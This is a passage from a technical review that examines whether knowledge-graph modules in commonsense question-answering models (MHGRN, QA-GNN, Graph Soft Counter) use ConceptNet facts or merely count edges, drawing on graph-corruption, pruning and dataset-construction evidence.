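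Swapping labels across all of ConceptNet would also lower the accuracy of a model that only counted AtLocation edges, so the drop does not show that the models use facts.

On OpenBookQA, by contrast, corrupting the graph had little effect. The original graph raised MHGRN's accuracy by 6 points, and each corrupted graph still raised it by at least 5. Deleting the edges lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, or two questions out of 500, which could easily be due to chance. The Relation Network scored exactly the same with the edges deleted as with the original graph. Both models' advantage over the baseline therefore hardly depended on ConceptNet's edges at test time.

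Raman and colleagues held that a model should do worse with a graph that makes little sense. Both models failed this test on OpenBookQA but passed it on CommonsenseQA, where they did worse with every corrupted graph, including those from RL-RR. Raman and colleagues still concluded from the CommonsenseQA results that the models were not using the graph faithfully, because accuracy stayed high with the graphs from RL-RR.

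On CommonsenseQA, the eight results for the simple methods are all 51.0%, 52.2% or 53.4%, allowing for rounding. These values are evenly spaced, about 15 questions apart. Averages over three runs would not normally repeat like this, and it is unclear why they do. Both models lose the gain under all four methods, but the small differences between the methods are not worth interpreting.

### Zeros and noise in place of the graph

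Raman and colleagues ran three more tests to see whether the corrupted graphs were any better than noise. In two, they replaced the vector that the graph module passes to the classifier, once with zeros and once with random numbers. In the third, they kept the module running but gave it random vectors for the concepts and relation types.

| Condition | CommonsenseQA, Relation Network | CommonsenseQA, MHGRN | OpenBookQA, Relation Network | OpenBookQA, MHGRN |
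|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-graph baseline | 53.41 | 53.41 | 62.00 | 62.00 |
| Original graph | 56.87 | 57.21 | 66.80 | 68.00 |
| Graph vector of zeros | 53.10 | 53.99 | 64.80 | 66.40 |
| Random graph vector | 52.60 | 52.48 | 64.75 | 65.90 |
| Random concept and relation vectors | 53.02 | 54.03 | 64.45 | 64.85 |

The zero vector is the most revealing of the three because it is the same for every answer choice and so carries no information about which one is right. With it, both models' accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell to about the no-graph level, so nearly all of the gain there depended on what the module passed to the classifier at test time.

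On OpenBookQA, MHGRN with a zero vector still scored 66.4%, 4.4 points above the baseline. About three quarters of its gain therefore did not depend on the graph at test time. For the Relation Network, the share was a little under 60%. This part of the gain must come from some difference between how the models and the baseline were trained, which may be unrelated to the facts in ConceptNet. MHGRN's 68.0% is also higher than the 66.9% that Feng and colleagues reported for the same module with the much larger RoBERTa-large, so the details of training seem to matter a lot on this benchmark.

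Raman and colleagues took the lower OpenBookQA scores with noise as a sign that the corrupted graphs contain "measurably useful information beyond just noise". But models scored higher than with noise even when the graph had only 10 edges. MHGRN scored 67.6% with that graph and 66.4% with zeros, and the Relation Network scored 66.8% and 64.8%. Ten edges from all of ConceptNet can't have helped with many of the 500 questions.

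MHGRN could still have got some information from the vectors of the concepts in the question and answer, which deletion does not remove. This explanation works less well for the Relation Network, which processes only linked pairs of concepts and would have had almost none left. The training data may have included answer choices with few or no edges, so that both models learned to handle them, but it would not have included a graph vector of zeros. If so, the noise tests slightly exaggerate how much the models depended on the graph.

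### What the learned corruption proves

After RL-RR had corrupted its graph, MHGRN scored 55.5% on CommonsenseQA, even though the graph's average edge had a plausibility of only 0.314. A model can therefore benefit from a graph that makes little sense, so a gain in accuracy from a graph doesn't prove that the model is following the facts in it.

The result is much weaker as evidence about corruption in general. The agent used the true answers to search for a graph that would preserve accuracy, so its success shows that such graphs exist, not that they are common. Relation replacement better shows the effect of wrong labels that haven't been tuned to the model, and on CommonsenseQA it removed the entire gain.

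Comparing the two methods also shows that the models respond to relation types. Relation replacement and RL-RR produce graphs with the same links, the same concept vectors and nearly the same average plausibility. MHGRN scored 52.2% with relation replacement and 55.5% with RL-RR, a difference of about 41 questions that Raman and colleagues found to be statistically significant. Since only the relation labels differ, MHGRN must be using information in them that the plausibility score does not measure.

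The agent may have learned a kind of code. If MHGRN has learned to raise an answer's score when its subgraph contains many edges of some type, the agent could put that type, or another that the module treats the same way, on edges around likely answers. The resulting triples would be nonsense to a person but still useful to the model. This is speculation, because the accuracy scores do not show which labels the agent chose or how the model responded to them.

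On OpenBookQA, MHGRN scored 67.7% with the graph corrupted by RL-RR and 67.6% after ordinary deletion, so RL-RR's search wasn't needed to find a corrupted graph that preserved accuracy.

### Recommender systems

Raman and colleagues ran the same tests on two recommender systems, KGCN and RippleNet, which use a graph of facts about items such as films or music. They trained on only 20% of the Last.FM training data and 40% of the MovieLens-20M training data, because a graph is most useful to a recommender when there is little data about users. The scores are AUC, the percentage chance that a system ranks an item the user engaged with above one they did not. Random guessing scores 50.

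| Graph at test time | Last.FM, KGCN | Last.FM, RippleNet | MovieLens, KGCN | MovieLens, RippleNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | 50.75 | 50.75 | 91.30 | 91.30 |
| Original | 55.99 | 56.23 | 96.62 | 97.46 |
| Relation swapping | 55.98 | 56.23 | 96.62 | 97.46 |
| Relation replacement | 55.98 | 56.22 | 96.50 | 97.45 |
| Edge rewiring | 55.98 | 53.74 | 96.24 | 93.42 |
| Edge deletion | 50.96 | 45.98 | 90.36 | 90.22 |
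| RL-RR | 56.04 | 56.28 | 96.53 | 97.25 |
| Random neighbours | 55.91 | 51.04 | 96.21 | 92.11 |

Here, changing the relation types made almost no difference, but deleting edges did serious harm. Rewiring the links also hurt RippleNet, removing about half of its gain on Last.FM and about two thirds on MovieLens. KGCN did nearly as well with random neighbours as with the real ones. Raman and colleagues suggest that RippleNet is more sensitive to the links because it takes edge direction into account.

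Giving KGCN random neighbours had little effect on its score, but removing all its neighbours lowered the score to about the no-graph level. The deletion test alone would have been misleading, because that drop looks like evidence that the model uses the facts. The score may have dropped simply because KGCN was trained with neighbours and could not work without any.

### Robustness to noise

Raman and colleagues conclude in their conference slides that these models do not use graph information "in a way that makes sense to humans". They also had people rate the paths that MHGRN weighted most heavily, and the ratings were low even for the original graph. In the full paper, they add a more favourable interpretation, that the models can be robust to noisy graphs and can use a small amount of signal.

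The evidence for this reading is mixed. MHGRN can reasonably be called robust on CommonsenseQA, but only up to a point. It kept some of its gain when relation swapping had changed many of the edges, and lost all of it when the swapping was complete. This is how a model would behave if it used real information in the graph and could tolerate some errors. On OpenBookQA, the steady scores are weak evidence of robustness, because corrupting the graph does little harm to a model that gets little from it. In *SalKG* (2021), too, the most robust system was the one that relied least on the graph and could ignore it on any given question. With the Relation Network as its graph module, this system lost less than 1% when the relation labels were scrambled.

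Raman and colleagues also tried to explain why models sometimes do better with a corrupted graph than with the original. They found that some of ConceptNet's relation labels are wrong and that changing them occasionally corrects them. They give the Relation Network on CommonsenseQA as an example, but in their results it scored lower on that dataset with every corrupted graph. They may have meant OpenBookQA, where corrupting the graph with RL-RR raised its accuracy from 66.8% to 67.3%.

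Corrections are unlikely to explain much of even that increase. RL-RR can only choose from the relation types that the scoring model rates least plausible, so it would rarely pick the right one unless the scoring model had rated it wrongly. The increase is also only two or three questions, and relation swapping produced an increase of one question without using the answers.

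## Can counting edges replace the reasoning module?

Raman and colleagues corrupted the graph and left the trained model unchanged, whereas Wang and colleagues kept ConceptNet as it was and looked for parts of the graph module that they could remove. They then built a replacement that does little more than add up numbers attached to edges, and it scored higher than KagNet, MHGRN and QA-GNN. They inferred that the larger modules "may only carry out some simple reasoning such as counting". The scores are good evidence that counting is enough to match these modules, but much weaker evidence about what the modules do.

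### Pruning the modules

To find out which parts of a module matter, Wang and colleagues used sparse variational dropout, a method for shrinking neural networks. Molchanov, Ashukha and Vetrov (2017), in *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks*, developed it from dropout, a training technique that randomly disturbs a network so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any one part. In their version every weight has its own amount of noise:

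$$w = \theta\,(1 + \sqrt{\alpha}\,\varepsilon), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

Here θ is the value that the weight would have without noise, α sets the amount of noise, and ε is a fresh random number. Training adjusts both θ and α to maximise

$$\text{expected log-likelihood of the correct answers} \;-\; \text{penalty}$$

The penalty shrinks as α grows, so training adds noise to weights that don't matter for the predictions, and their θ drifts towards zero. α stays small for weights that do matter, because noise on them makes the predictions worse. The method then deletes every weight whose log α is above 3. At that threshold, the noise is about 4.5 times as large as the weight, which corresponds to ordinary dropout that switches the weight off 95% of the time.

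Molchanov and colleagues used this to delete all but one in every 280 weights in a small image classifier, with no loss of accuracy. When they trained a network on images with random labels, which it could fit only by memorising them, the method deleted every weight.

Wang and colleagues applied the method to every linear layer of the three graph modules and trained the modules on CommonsenseQA. They then looked at the share of weights left in each layer.

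| Part of the module | What it does | Weights remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Layer for the initial concept vectors (all three modules) | Takes in which concept each node stands for | Almost none |
| Layer for relevance scores (QA-GNN) | Takes in how well each concept fits the question | Almost none |
| Layer for node types (QA-GNN) | Takes in whether a concept comes from the question or the answer | Few |
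| Query and key layers (QA-GNN) | Set the attention weights between nodes | Few |
| Value layer (QA-GNN) | Produces the content that nodes pass on | More than in the query and key layers |
| Edge encoder (QA-GNN) | Takes in the relation type and the node types at both ends | Many |
| Final layer (QA-GNN) | Produces the score | The largest share |

The result for concept vectors matters most. Without them, the nodes for *classroom* and *whale* start out identical, and the module can distinguish them only by their node types and links. Node types are still available after pruning because the edge encoder also receives them. Wang and colleagues suggest that attention, with so few query and key weights left, may reduce to a simple linear operation.

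Pruning did not lower accuracy. On the in-house CommonsenseQA test, the pruned KagNet scored 70.5% against 69.0% for the original, the pruned MHGRN 72.7% against 71.1%, and the pruned QA-GNN 73.6% against 73.4%. The scores for the originals are the ones that Yasunaga and colleagues had published, and the pruned models may have had different training settings. The improvements may therefore not be due to pruning, but the argument depends only on accuracy not falling.

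Molchanov and colleagues found that when training starts from random weights, the method deletes many of them before training has made them useful. With larger networks they avoided this by starting from a trained network, and they also describe phasing in the penalty. Wang and colleagues mention neither precaution. If they took neither, the method may have deleted the concept vectors early in training, when the text encoder was already answering most of the questions. Even so, the modules reached their usual accuracy without these vectors.

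### The Graph Soft Counter

Wang and colleagues built their replacement, the Graph Soft Counter (GSC), around the edge encoder, which was the hardest part to prune. GSC has no concept vectors, relevance scores or attention, but it keeps the node that QA-GNN adds for the question and answer choice. They call this the context node.

GSC uses a small neural network to give each edge a single number between 0 and 1, based on the relation type and the types of the two nodes it connects. The four node types are question concept, answer concept, other retrieved concept and context node. The 38 relation types are the 17 merged ConceptNet types, two types for links to the context node, and the reverses of all 19. Each fact therefore appears as two edges, one in each direction.

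The small network receives only these labels, which allow just 4 × 38 × 4 = 608 combinations, so a table of 608 numbers could replace it after training. That table would contain everything GSC has learned about how to use ConceptNet.

The rest of the module has no trainable parameters. Every node starts with a value of zero, and two rounds of addition follow. If s is the number on an edge, and a is the value of a node, then the rounds are

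$$a_v^{(1)} = \sum_{u \to v} s_{u \to v}$$

$$a_v^{(2)} = \sum_{u \to v} \left( s_{u \to v} + a_u^{(1)} \right)$$

In the first round, each node adds up the numbers on the edges that point to it. In the second, each edge also carries the total of the node it comes from, and the nodes add up again. (The code that Wang and colleagues printed has an undefined variable in the adding step. Zhang (2021), in *Knowledge Reasoning with Graph Neural Networks*, a dissertation by one of the co-authors, corrects it.) The value of the context node c is the graph score, and the system adds it to a score computed from the text vector:

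$$\text{score} = \text{text score} + a_c^{(2)}$$

This simplifies a great deal if the subgraph contains only concepts from the question and the answer choice, which is the setting in which GSC did best. Each of those concepts has a link to the context node. An edge that points to the context node therefore enters the total directly in the second round, and every other edge enters it through the concept that it points to. Each edge counts exactly once, so

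$$a_c^{(2)} = \sum_k N_k\, s_k$$

where k is a combination of relation type and node types, N is the number of edges of that kind, and s is the number that GSC has learned for it. The graph score is a weighted count of edges and nothing more. Although there are two rounds, the score doesn't depend on whether any two edges form a chain.

### A worked example

The earlier illustration asked where a child sits at a desk, with the choices "schoolroom" and "library". Most of the facts for "schoolroom" went through *classroom*, which appears in neither the question nor the choice. Without *classroom*, both choices have the same two facts, one about a desk's location and one about a child being able to sit, so GSC would give them the same graph score. So suppose the graph also contains (child, AtLocation, schoolroom).

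Suppose too that GSC has learned these values, all of them invented:

- 0.3 for AtLocation from a question concept to an answer concept, and 0.2 for the reverse
- 0.6 for CapableOf between two question concepts, and 0.4 for the reverse
- 0.1 for a link to or from the context node

For "schoolroom", the two rounds go as follows.

| Concept | Values that arrive in round 1 | Total | Amount added to the context node in round 2 |
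|---|---|---|---|
| *child* | 0.2 from *schoolroom*, 0.4 from *sit*, 0.1 from context | 0.7 | 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 |
| *sit* | 0.6 from *child*, 0.1 from context | 0.7 | 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 |
| *desk* | 0.2 from *schoolroom*, 0.1 from context | 0.3 | 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 |
| *schoolroom* | 0.3 from *child*, 0.3 from *desk*, 0.1 from context | 0.7 | 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 |

The graph score is 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 2.8. Adding up the edges directly also gives 2.8, with 1.0 from the two AtLocation facts, 1.0 from the CapableOf fact and 0.8 from the eight links to and from the context node.

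"Library" has one fewer AtLocation fact than "schoolroom", so its graph score is 2.3. The system picks "schoolroom" unless the text score for "library" is more than 0.5 higher than the one for "schoolroom". The fact that a child can sit adds 1.0 to both graph scores, more than any other fact, but doesn't affect which choice the system picks because it raises both equally.

### How well counting works

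GSC has about 3,000 trainable parameters, compared with 547,000 for MHGRN, 700,000 for KagNet and 2.8 million for QA-GNN. About 1,600 of GSC's parameters are in the edge network, and the rest are probably in the layer that computes the text score. GSC also does not need the fixed concept vectors that the other three modules use, which contain about 818 million numbers, or roughly 1,000 per concept. It trained in about two hours on one graphics processor, while the other methods often took more than ten hours.

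Wang and colleagues also built a simpler "hard counter". It counts how often each combination of relation type and node types occurs in the subgraph and passes the counts to a two-layer network, with no rounds of addition. One version uses single edges and the other two-hop features. The table compares the counters with QA-GNN, the best of the earlier modules. The text encoder is RoBERTa-large except in the last column.

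| System | CommonsenseQA (in-house development) | CommonsenseQA (in-house test) | OpenBookQA (test) | OpenBookQA with AristoRoBERTa (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | 73.1 (±0.5) | 68.7 (±0.6) | 64.8 (±2.4) | 78.4 (±1.6) |
| QA-GNN | 76.5 (±0.2) | 73.4 (±0.9) | 67.8 (±2.8) | 82.8 (±1.6) |
| Hard counter, one hop | 78.0 (±0.1) | 73.6 (±0.1) | – | – |
| Hard counter, two hops | 78.3 (±0.1) | 74.1 (±0.1) | – | – |
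| GSC | 79.1 (±0.2) | 74.5 (±0.4) | 70.3 (±0.8) | 86.7 (±0.5) |

On the CommonsenseQA test, GSC leads QA-GNN by 1.1 points, or about 13 questions, which is close to the variation between QA-GNN's own runs. On the official test the two are almost level: Wang and colleagues give 76.2% for GSC and 76.1% for QA-GNN, and Zhang gives 76.4% for GSC. On OpenBookQA, GSC's 2.5-point lead with plain RoBERTa depends on a correction Wang and colleagues made to QA-GNN's published score. Its lead with AristoRoBERTa is more convincing, at 3.9 points, or about 20 of 500 questions. On the official OpenBookQA leaderboard, Zhang lists GSC at 87.4%, just above the much larger UnifiedQA at 87.2%.

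The earlier modules' scores come from Yasunaga and colleagues, while Wang and colleagues trained the counters themselves, so some of the difference may be due to training. It is safer to conclude that the counters match the best graph modules than that they beat them. Even a match is striking, because the QA-GNN paper describes its model as reasoning jointly over text and graph, and a weighted sum of edge labels added at least as much accuracy.

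The hard counter is a useful check because it is clearly not a reasoning module. It also helps to interpret GSC. If both work on the same subgraph, GSC's graph score is a weighted sum of the same counts that the one-hop hard counter uses, so GSC has no extra information. Its extra 0.9 points on the test must then come from how it combines the counts or how it was trained.

Wang and colleagues then let GSC retrieve more of ConceptNet. With only the concepts in the question and answer, usually fewer than 32, it scored 74.5%. Raising the limit to 32, 64, 128 and 256 concepts gave 74.4%, 73.9%, 72.8% and 73.9%. They concluded that one-hop retrieval is enough for their method.

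Intermediate concepts such as *classroom* might still help a model that represents paths, such as MHGRN, even though they don't help GSC. GSC cannot follow a chain through them. In two rounds, an edge adds to the context node's total only if it points to that node or to a question or answer concept. If *classroom* is in the subgraph, its edges to *child* and *schoolroom* count, but they count the same whether or not they are part of a path between those two concepts.

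### The learned edge values

GSC has so few values that it is possible to see what it learned. Wang and colleagues list the 30 combinations with the highest values and explain that those with higher values can contribute more to the final graph score. Some of them are below, with their original relation labels.

| From | Relation | To | Value | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question concept | desires (reversed) | Question concept | 0.963 | 1 |
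| Question concept | desires | Question concept | 0.890 | 2 |
| Question concept | has subevent (reversed) | Question concept | 0.878 | 3 |
| Question concept | is | Question concept | 0.847 | 4 |
| Answer concept | is | Question concept | 0.307 | 10 |
| Answer concept | has property | Question concept | 0.242 | 14 |
| Answer concept | desires | Question concept | 0.221 | 15 |
| Question concept | desires (reversed) | Answer concept | 0.131 | 20 |
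| Question concept | is at location of | Question concept | 0.101 | 21 |
| Other concept | is | Question concept | 0.061 | 27 |
| Question concept | is the antonym of | Question concept | 0.040 | 30 |

The top nine are all links between two question concepts, as are 20 of the 30. Those links cannot normally help GSC choose an answer. Every choice comes with the same question, so the question concepts and the edges among them are the same in each subgraph. For two choices y and y′, the difference in score is

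$$\text{score}(y) - \text{score}(y') = t(y) - t(y') + \sum_k \big(N_k(y) - N_k(y')\big)\, s_k$$

where t is the text score. If k is a link between question concepts, the two counts are equal and the term is zero, whatever value GSC has learned. This is what happened with the CapableOf fact in the worked example.

Training doesn't directly push these values up either, because the usual loss depends only on the differences between the choices' scores, and these values cancel out of those differences. They still change during training because one small network produces all 608 values, so adjusting the value for one combination also shifts others. The highest values in the list are therefore probably side effects of fitting other values, and they are weak evidence of what matters for the answer.

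The number of links between question concepts can sometimes differ between choices. If a word appears in both the question and one of the choices, a system might label it as an answer concept for that choice only. A limit on the number of concepts could also remove a question concept from some subgraphs but not others. These cases seem too unusual to explain why such links dominate the list. The hard counter is different because its network can combine counts non-linearly. For example, it could give less weight to links with the answer when the question has many links of its own.

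Only the values for edges with an answer concept at one end can separate the choices. Both directions of a fact contribute. If an answer concept desires a question concept, the fact adds 0.221 in one direction and 0.131 in the other, or 0.352 in total. An AtLocation fact between a question concept and an answer concept adds less than 0.08, because neither direction is in the top 30. So the fact that desks are found in schoolrooms would have only a small effect in the model these values come from.

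The effect of these edges on the answers depends on both their values and how much their counts differ between choices. A relation with a value of only 0.03 gives a choice with ten more such edges than its rival an advantage of 0.3. No combination with RelatedTo is in the top 30, but such vague links could still matter if they are common. Ranking the relations by importance would require multiplying each value by the typical difference in counts, which the list does not include.

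### Do the larger modules count?

Wang and colleagues draw their main conclusion about the modules that GSC replaced. They word it cautiously in places, but also write that the hard counter's results "prove that counting is an essential functionality" of current systems. Zhang goes further and writes that the graph neural network "essentially works as a counter in the QA reasoning process".

The results from counters such as GSC show that edge counts are enough to reach this accuracy, but equal accuracy doesn't show that QA-GNN also relies on counting. A module that followed the facts could agree with GSC on most questions simply because right answers tend to have more links to the question, as a result of how the benchmarks were made.

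Gains on CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA are no longer evidence that a module reasons over facts, because an edge counter that cannot tell one question concept from another gets the same gains. Designers had cited these gains as a sign that their modules reason in this way.

Wang and colleagues also offer the pruning results and the overlap in predictions as evidence about the larger modules. The pruning results are the better evidence because they at least involve the modules themselves. However, Wang and colleagues trained the pruned modules with a penalty that encourages the removal of weights, and the experiment with random labels suggests that this penalty can change what a network learns. A pruned QA-GNN that ignores concept vectors shows that the design can work without them, but the original QA-GNN, trained without the penalty, might have used them.

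To test whether the original trained module depends on the concept vectors, researchers could swap them among concepts, which would keep the inputs fairly familiar. Raman and colleagues ran a similar test on MHGRN, which lost most of its gain on CommonsenseQA when they replaced its concept and relation vectors with random ones. Because they replaced both at once, the result doesn't show whether MHGRN depended on the concept vectors.

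Even if the original modules ignore concept vectors, they might do something other than count edges. The pruned QA-GNN keeps its edge encoder and some of its value layers, and it still passes messages over several rounds. It could therefore respond to patterns that GSC cannot detect, such as an AtLocation edge followed by a Causes edge. The pruning results favour the typed-structure hypothesis over the facts hypothesis, at least for the pruned models, but they do not show that the models use only edge counts, the simplest kind of typed structure.

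The overlap evidence is weaker. Wang and colleagues compared the questions GSC answered correctly on the CommonsenseQA test with those other models answered correctly. The overlap was largest with another run of GSC, followed by QA-GNN, MHGRN and RoBERTa without a graph. The models' accuracy follows the same order, and Wang and colleagues took this match as a sign that GSC behaves much like the other graph modules and that its reasoning ability "basically covers" theirs.

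Accuracy alone would produce this order, because a more accurate model overlaps more with GSC however it works. If two models made their mistakes independently, the share of questions both got right would be the product of their accuracies, which for GSC is 55% with QA-GNN, 53% with MHGRN and 51% with RoBERTa. Sharing a text encoder also increases the overlap. Wang and colleagues give this as the reason that ALBERT, the only model in the comparison with a different encoder, overlapped least with GSC.

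They also report that two runs of GSC had a correct overlap of "only 69%", which they blame on noise in the dataset. If this is a share of all the questions, it is quite high, since two models that each score 74.5% can overlap by at most 74.5% and would overlap by 55.5% if their mistakes were independent. Each run would have correctly answered about 68 questions that the other got wrong. QA-GNN's whole gain over the no-graph baseline is only about 58 questions, so any comparison between GSC and QA-GNN has to allow for differences of this size between runs. It would be more informative to check whether QA-GNN and GSC correctly answer the same questions among those that RoBERTa gets wrong without a graph.

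There is also some evidence against the counting explanation on OpenBookQA. When Raman and colleagues deleted almost every edge, MHGRN kept nearly all of its gain, which it should have lost if the gain came from counting edges at test time. Other modules, including QA-GNN, may behave differently.

On CommonsenseQA, MHGRN lost its gain when the graph was corrupted, but that is consistent with either using the facts or counting edges. A test that distinguishes the two has to change the facts while preserving everything GSC counts. Shuffling relation types within each subgraph is not enough, because a label might move from an edge between two question concepts to an edge with the answer, and GSC gives those different values. The shuffling or rewiring has to stay among edges that join the same kinds of nodes. In the worked example, replacing (child, AtLocation, schoolroom) with (sit, AtLocation,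 schoolroom) makes a sensible fact senseless but leaves GSC's score at exactly 2.8. If a trained QA-GNN only counts, changes like this should not affect its answers.

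## Why would a count of edges point to the right answer?

A count of edges can help only if right answers tend to have more links to the question than wrong answers, or different kinds of links. In CommonsenseQA, this difference comes partly from how the dataset was made, because the right answers and most of the wrong ones were taken from ConceptNet. OpenBookQA's answers were not, so a count must be measuring something else there.

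### Building CommonsenseQA

Talmor and colleagues first filtered ConceptNet's triples, dropping those with vague relation types such as RelatedTo, those with the well-studied IsA relation, and those with a concept longer than four words. That left 236,208 triples with 22 relation types. They then grouped triples into sets of three with the same source concept and relation type. In one set, AtLocation edges run from *river* to *waterfall*, *bridge* and *valley*.

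A crowd worker saw the source concept and the targets, but not the relation, and wrote three questions. Each question had to mention the source concept and have only one of the three targets as its answer. The worker then added two more wrong choices, one from ConceptNet with the same relation to the source concept and one made up. Talmor and colleagues kept a question if at least one of two other workers answered it correctly.

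Workers didn't see the relation, so many of their questions aren't about it. For example, "What do audiences clap for?" came from an AtLocation triple. Overall, 47% of the questions came from AtLocation triples and another 17% from Causes triples.

### Three questions about a river

The table shows the questions from the *river* set in shortened form. The last two columns are based on the assumption that Talmor and colleagues list the added choices in the order workers added them.

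| Question | Right answer | Other two targets | Added from ConceptNet | Made up by the worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where on a river could you catch water in an upright cup? | waterfall | bridge, valley | pebble | mountain |
| Where could you stand to see water falling and stay dry? | bridge | waterfall, valley | stream | bottom |
| Where are you if you cross with wet feet and a dry body? | valley | waterfall, bridge | bank | island |

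In the first question, *river* has an AtLocation edge to each of "waterfall", "bridge", "valley" and "pebble". These edges add the same amount to all four graph scores, so they can't distinguish between the four answers. "Mountain" doesn't need such an edge, although ConceptNet might contain one. Counting these edges can therefore rule out "mountain" at best.

To choose among the other four, a counter needs links to other concepts in the question, such as *cup* or *water*. Suppose ConceptNet links *water* to *waterfall* but to none of the other choices. The count then favours "waterfall", which is right. But the second question also mentions water, so the same link favours "waterfall" there, where it is wrong. The link is equally true in both cases, and only the text encoder can distinguish catching water from staying dry.

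A note on Tel-Aviv University's *CommonsenseQA LeaderBoard* warns that ConceptNet may help to filter out the choice that the worker made up, which could reduce five choices to four. The university's home page for the dataset says that the leaderboard no longer accepts systems that use ConceptNet.

*On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks* (Cui, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) gives a different account, in which neither added choice is linked to the source concept. Under that account, counting edges could rule out those two choices. But it conflicts with the original description of the dataset, and the leaderboard note also fits the original description better.

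### How much could elimination explain?

Eliminating one choice raises the score from random guessing from 20% to only 25%, but it could help a good text encoder more. RoBERTa-large without a graph gets about 388 of the 1,241 in-house test questions wrong. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the four wrong choices, it picks the made-up one about 97 times. GSC answers about 72 more questions correctly than RoBERTa does alone. Elimination could explain that whole gain only if it always worked and RoBERTa's next choice was right about three quarters of the time, so it seems more likely to explain part of the gain.

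Wang and colleagues did not test this inference. A direct test would delete the made-up choice from every question and compare RoBERTa with and without GSC. If GSC helps mainly by eliminating that choice, most of its advantage should disappear.

The values that GSC learned are some evidence against this explanation. Nearly half of the questions came from AtLocation triples, so if GSC relies on AtLocation edges between question and answer concepts for elimination, it should give them fairly high values. Neither direction of that edge has one of the 30 highest values. However, Wang and colleagues don't state which benchmark the values come from, and even a small value can affect the answer.

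ConceptNet also contains a weak signal about the remaining choices. Talmor and colleagues tested a method that picks the choice whose vector is most similar to the question's, without training on the benchmark. It scored 29.1% with vectors built from ConceptNet and 22.3% with GloVe vectors, which are built from ordinary text. When they replaced the wrong choices with random concepts, the ConceptNet version scored 54.0%. Relatedness is therefore a much weaker guide when most of the wrong choices have the same relation to the source concept as the right answer than when they are random.

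Missing facts in ConceptNet are not the main difficulty. For *CommonsenseVIS* (2023), an expert judged that the retrieved paths covered the necessary knowledge for 91 of 100 CommonsenseQA questions. One exception was a question about which state might have the potato as its official vegetable (Maryland). But a relevant path to the right answer doesn't help an edge counter if the wrong choices have as many edges. Some questions would be hard even for a system that followed the facts. *VarBench* (2024) lists one in which the right answer is "indestructible" and the wrong ones include "unbreakable".

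Limited evidence from another benchmark suggests that a graph is most useful for questions derived from it. SocialIQA's questions about social situations are based on ATOMIC, a graph of everyday events with their causes and effects. In *Identify, Align, and Integrate*, Bauer and Bansal (2021) added text from a graph to each answer choice. In their strictest setting, ATOMIC raised BERT's accuracy on SocialIQA from 38.1% to 42.9%, while ConceptNet lowered it from 54.1% to 45.0%. The baselines differ because each graph supplied text for different questions, which made up only 2% and 6% of the data. ATOMIC also helped on MCScript2.0, which isn't based on it, so a good match in subject matter may be enough for a graph to help.

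### What a count could measure on OpenBookQA

Workers wrote the OpenBookQA questions without using ConceptNet. Mihaylov and colleagues gave each worker a science fact and asked for a second, everyday fact that could be combined with it. The worker turned the combination into a question and wrote all four choices. Two simple programs then tried to answer it, one by searching for relevant text and the other by word association. If either succeeded, the worker had to revise the question. Finally, at least four out of five other people had to answer it correctly.

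This procedure doesn't guarantee that any choice has an edge to the question. Results from *ProtoQA* (2020), another dataset, made up of everyday questions and their typical answers, suggest that such edges may be fairly uncommon. When *ProtoQA* matched keywords against ConceptNet, only 24.3% of the groups of equivalent answers had a link to their question.

On OpenBookQA, a count of edges might measure general relatedness. Mihaylov and colleagues give examples of questions that all their simple neural models answered correctly, and in these the right answer usually contains a word close in meaning to an important word in the question, such as "iron" in a question about magma. But the word-association check removed many of the questions for which relatedness was enough. A method that scores choices by how often their words occur near the question's words in a large body of text answered only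 21.2% of questions correctly, below the 25% expected from guessing.

A count might also measure how common a concept is. Common concepts have more edges in ConceptNet, so they are more likely to have an edge to a concept in the question by chance. This could favor the right answer if workers tended to use unusual things as wrong choices. The magma question includes "Silly Putty" as a wrong choice, and a model given only the choices answered 49.6% of the test questions correctly. The choices therefore contain a lot of information about the answer, but it's not known how much of it a count of edges picks up.

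The number of concepts in a choice may also help GSC find the right answer. Each concept adds a positive number to GSC's score through its links to the context node. A choice with three matched concepts therefore gets a higher score than a choice with one, even if ConceptNet contains no relevant facts. This could help because the right answer is the longest choice in 1,108 OpenBookQA questions and the shortest in 216. Some of that difference may come from ties, which are probably more common among short choices. Wang and colleagues did not test whether GSC benefits from concept frequency or from the number of concepts. They could do so by comparing GSC with a model that receives only those two numbers.

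### Replacing the facts with word associations

*Commonsense Knowledge in Word Associations and ConceptNet* (Liu, Cohn and Frermann, 2021) provides more direct evidence for relatedness. It compares ConceptNet with Small World of Words (SWOW), a graph of the words people say come to mind when they see a cue word. For "camping", these might include "hike" and "nature". An edge in SWOW records that two words are associated, but not how.

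They trained a Relation Network with each graph, using ALBERT as the text encoder. The table gives test accuracy, averaged over the best three of six runs.

| Graph | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8 (±0.8) | 63.5 (±1.4) |
| ConceptNet | 75.6 (±0.7) | 64.7 (±2.1) |
| SWOW | 74.4 (±0.4) | 66.4 (±1.0) |

ConceptNet did better on the benchmark built from it, and SWOW did better on the other, but neither difference was statistically significant. Only 15% of SWOW's edges are also in ConceptNet. Similar gains from such different sets of edges suggest that the modules may need only a rough indication of which concepts go together.

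Liu and colleagues also merged ConceptNet's 17 relation types into seven broad types, and then into one. Accuracy improved on both benchmarks, and the best results came from using one or seven types. Raman and colleagues found that swapping relation types removed MHGRN's gain on CommonsenseQA, but they swapped them only after training, so the two results are compatible. The Relation Network also received a vector for each concept, so Liu and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that counting was responsible for the improvement.

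### Shortcuts in the wording

Some shortcuts in these benchmarks come from the people who wrote the questions. Ten workers wrote more than 85% of CommonsenseQA. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) gave BERT-base the identity of each question's writer. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA, although the second increase could be due to chance. The paper also tested BERT on questions by workers whose writing was not in the training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on random questions for all five groups of workers. On CommonsenseQA, it was lower for two groups and higher for three.

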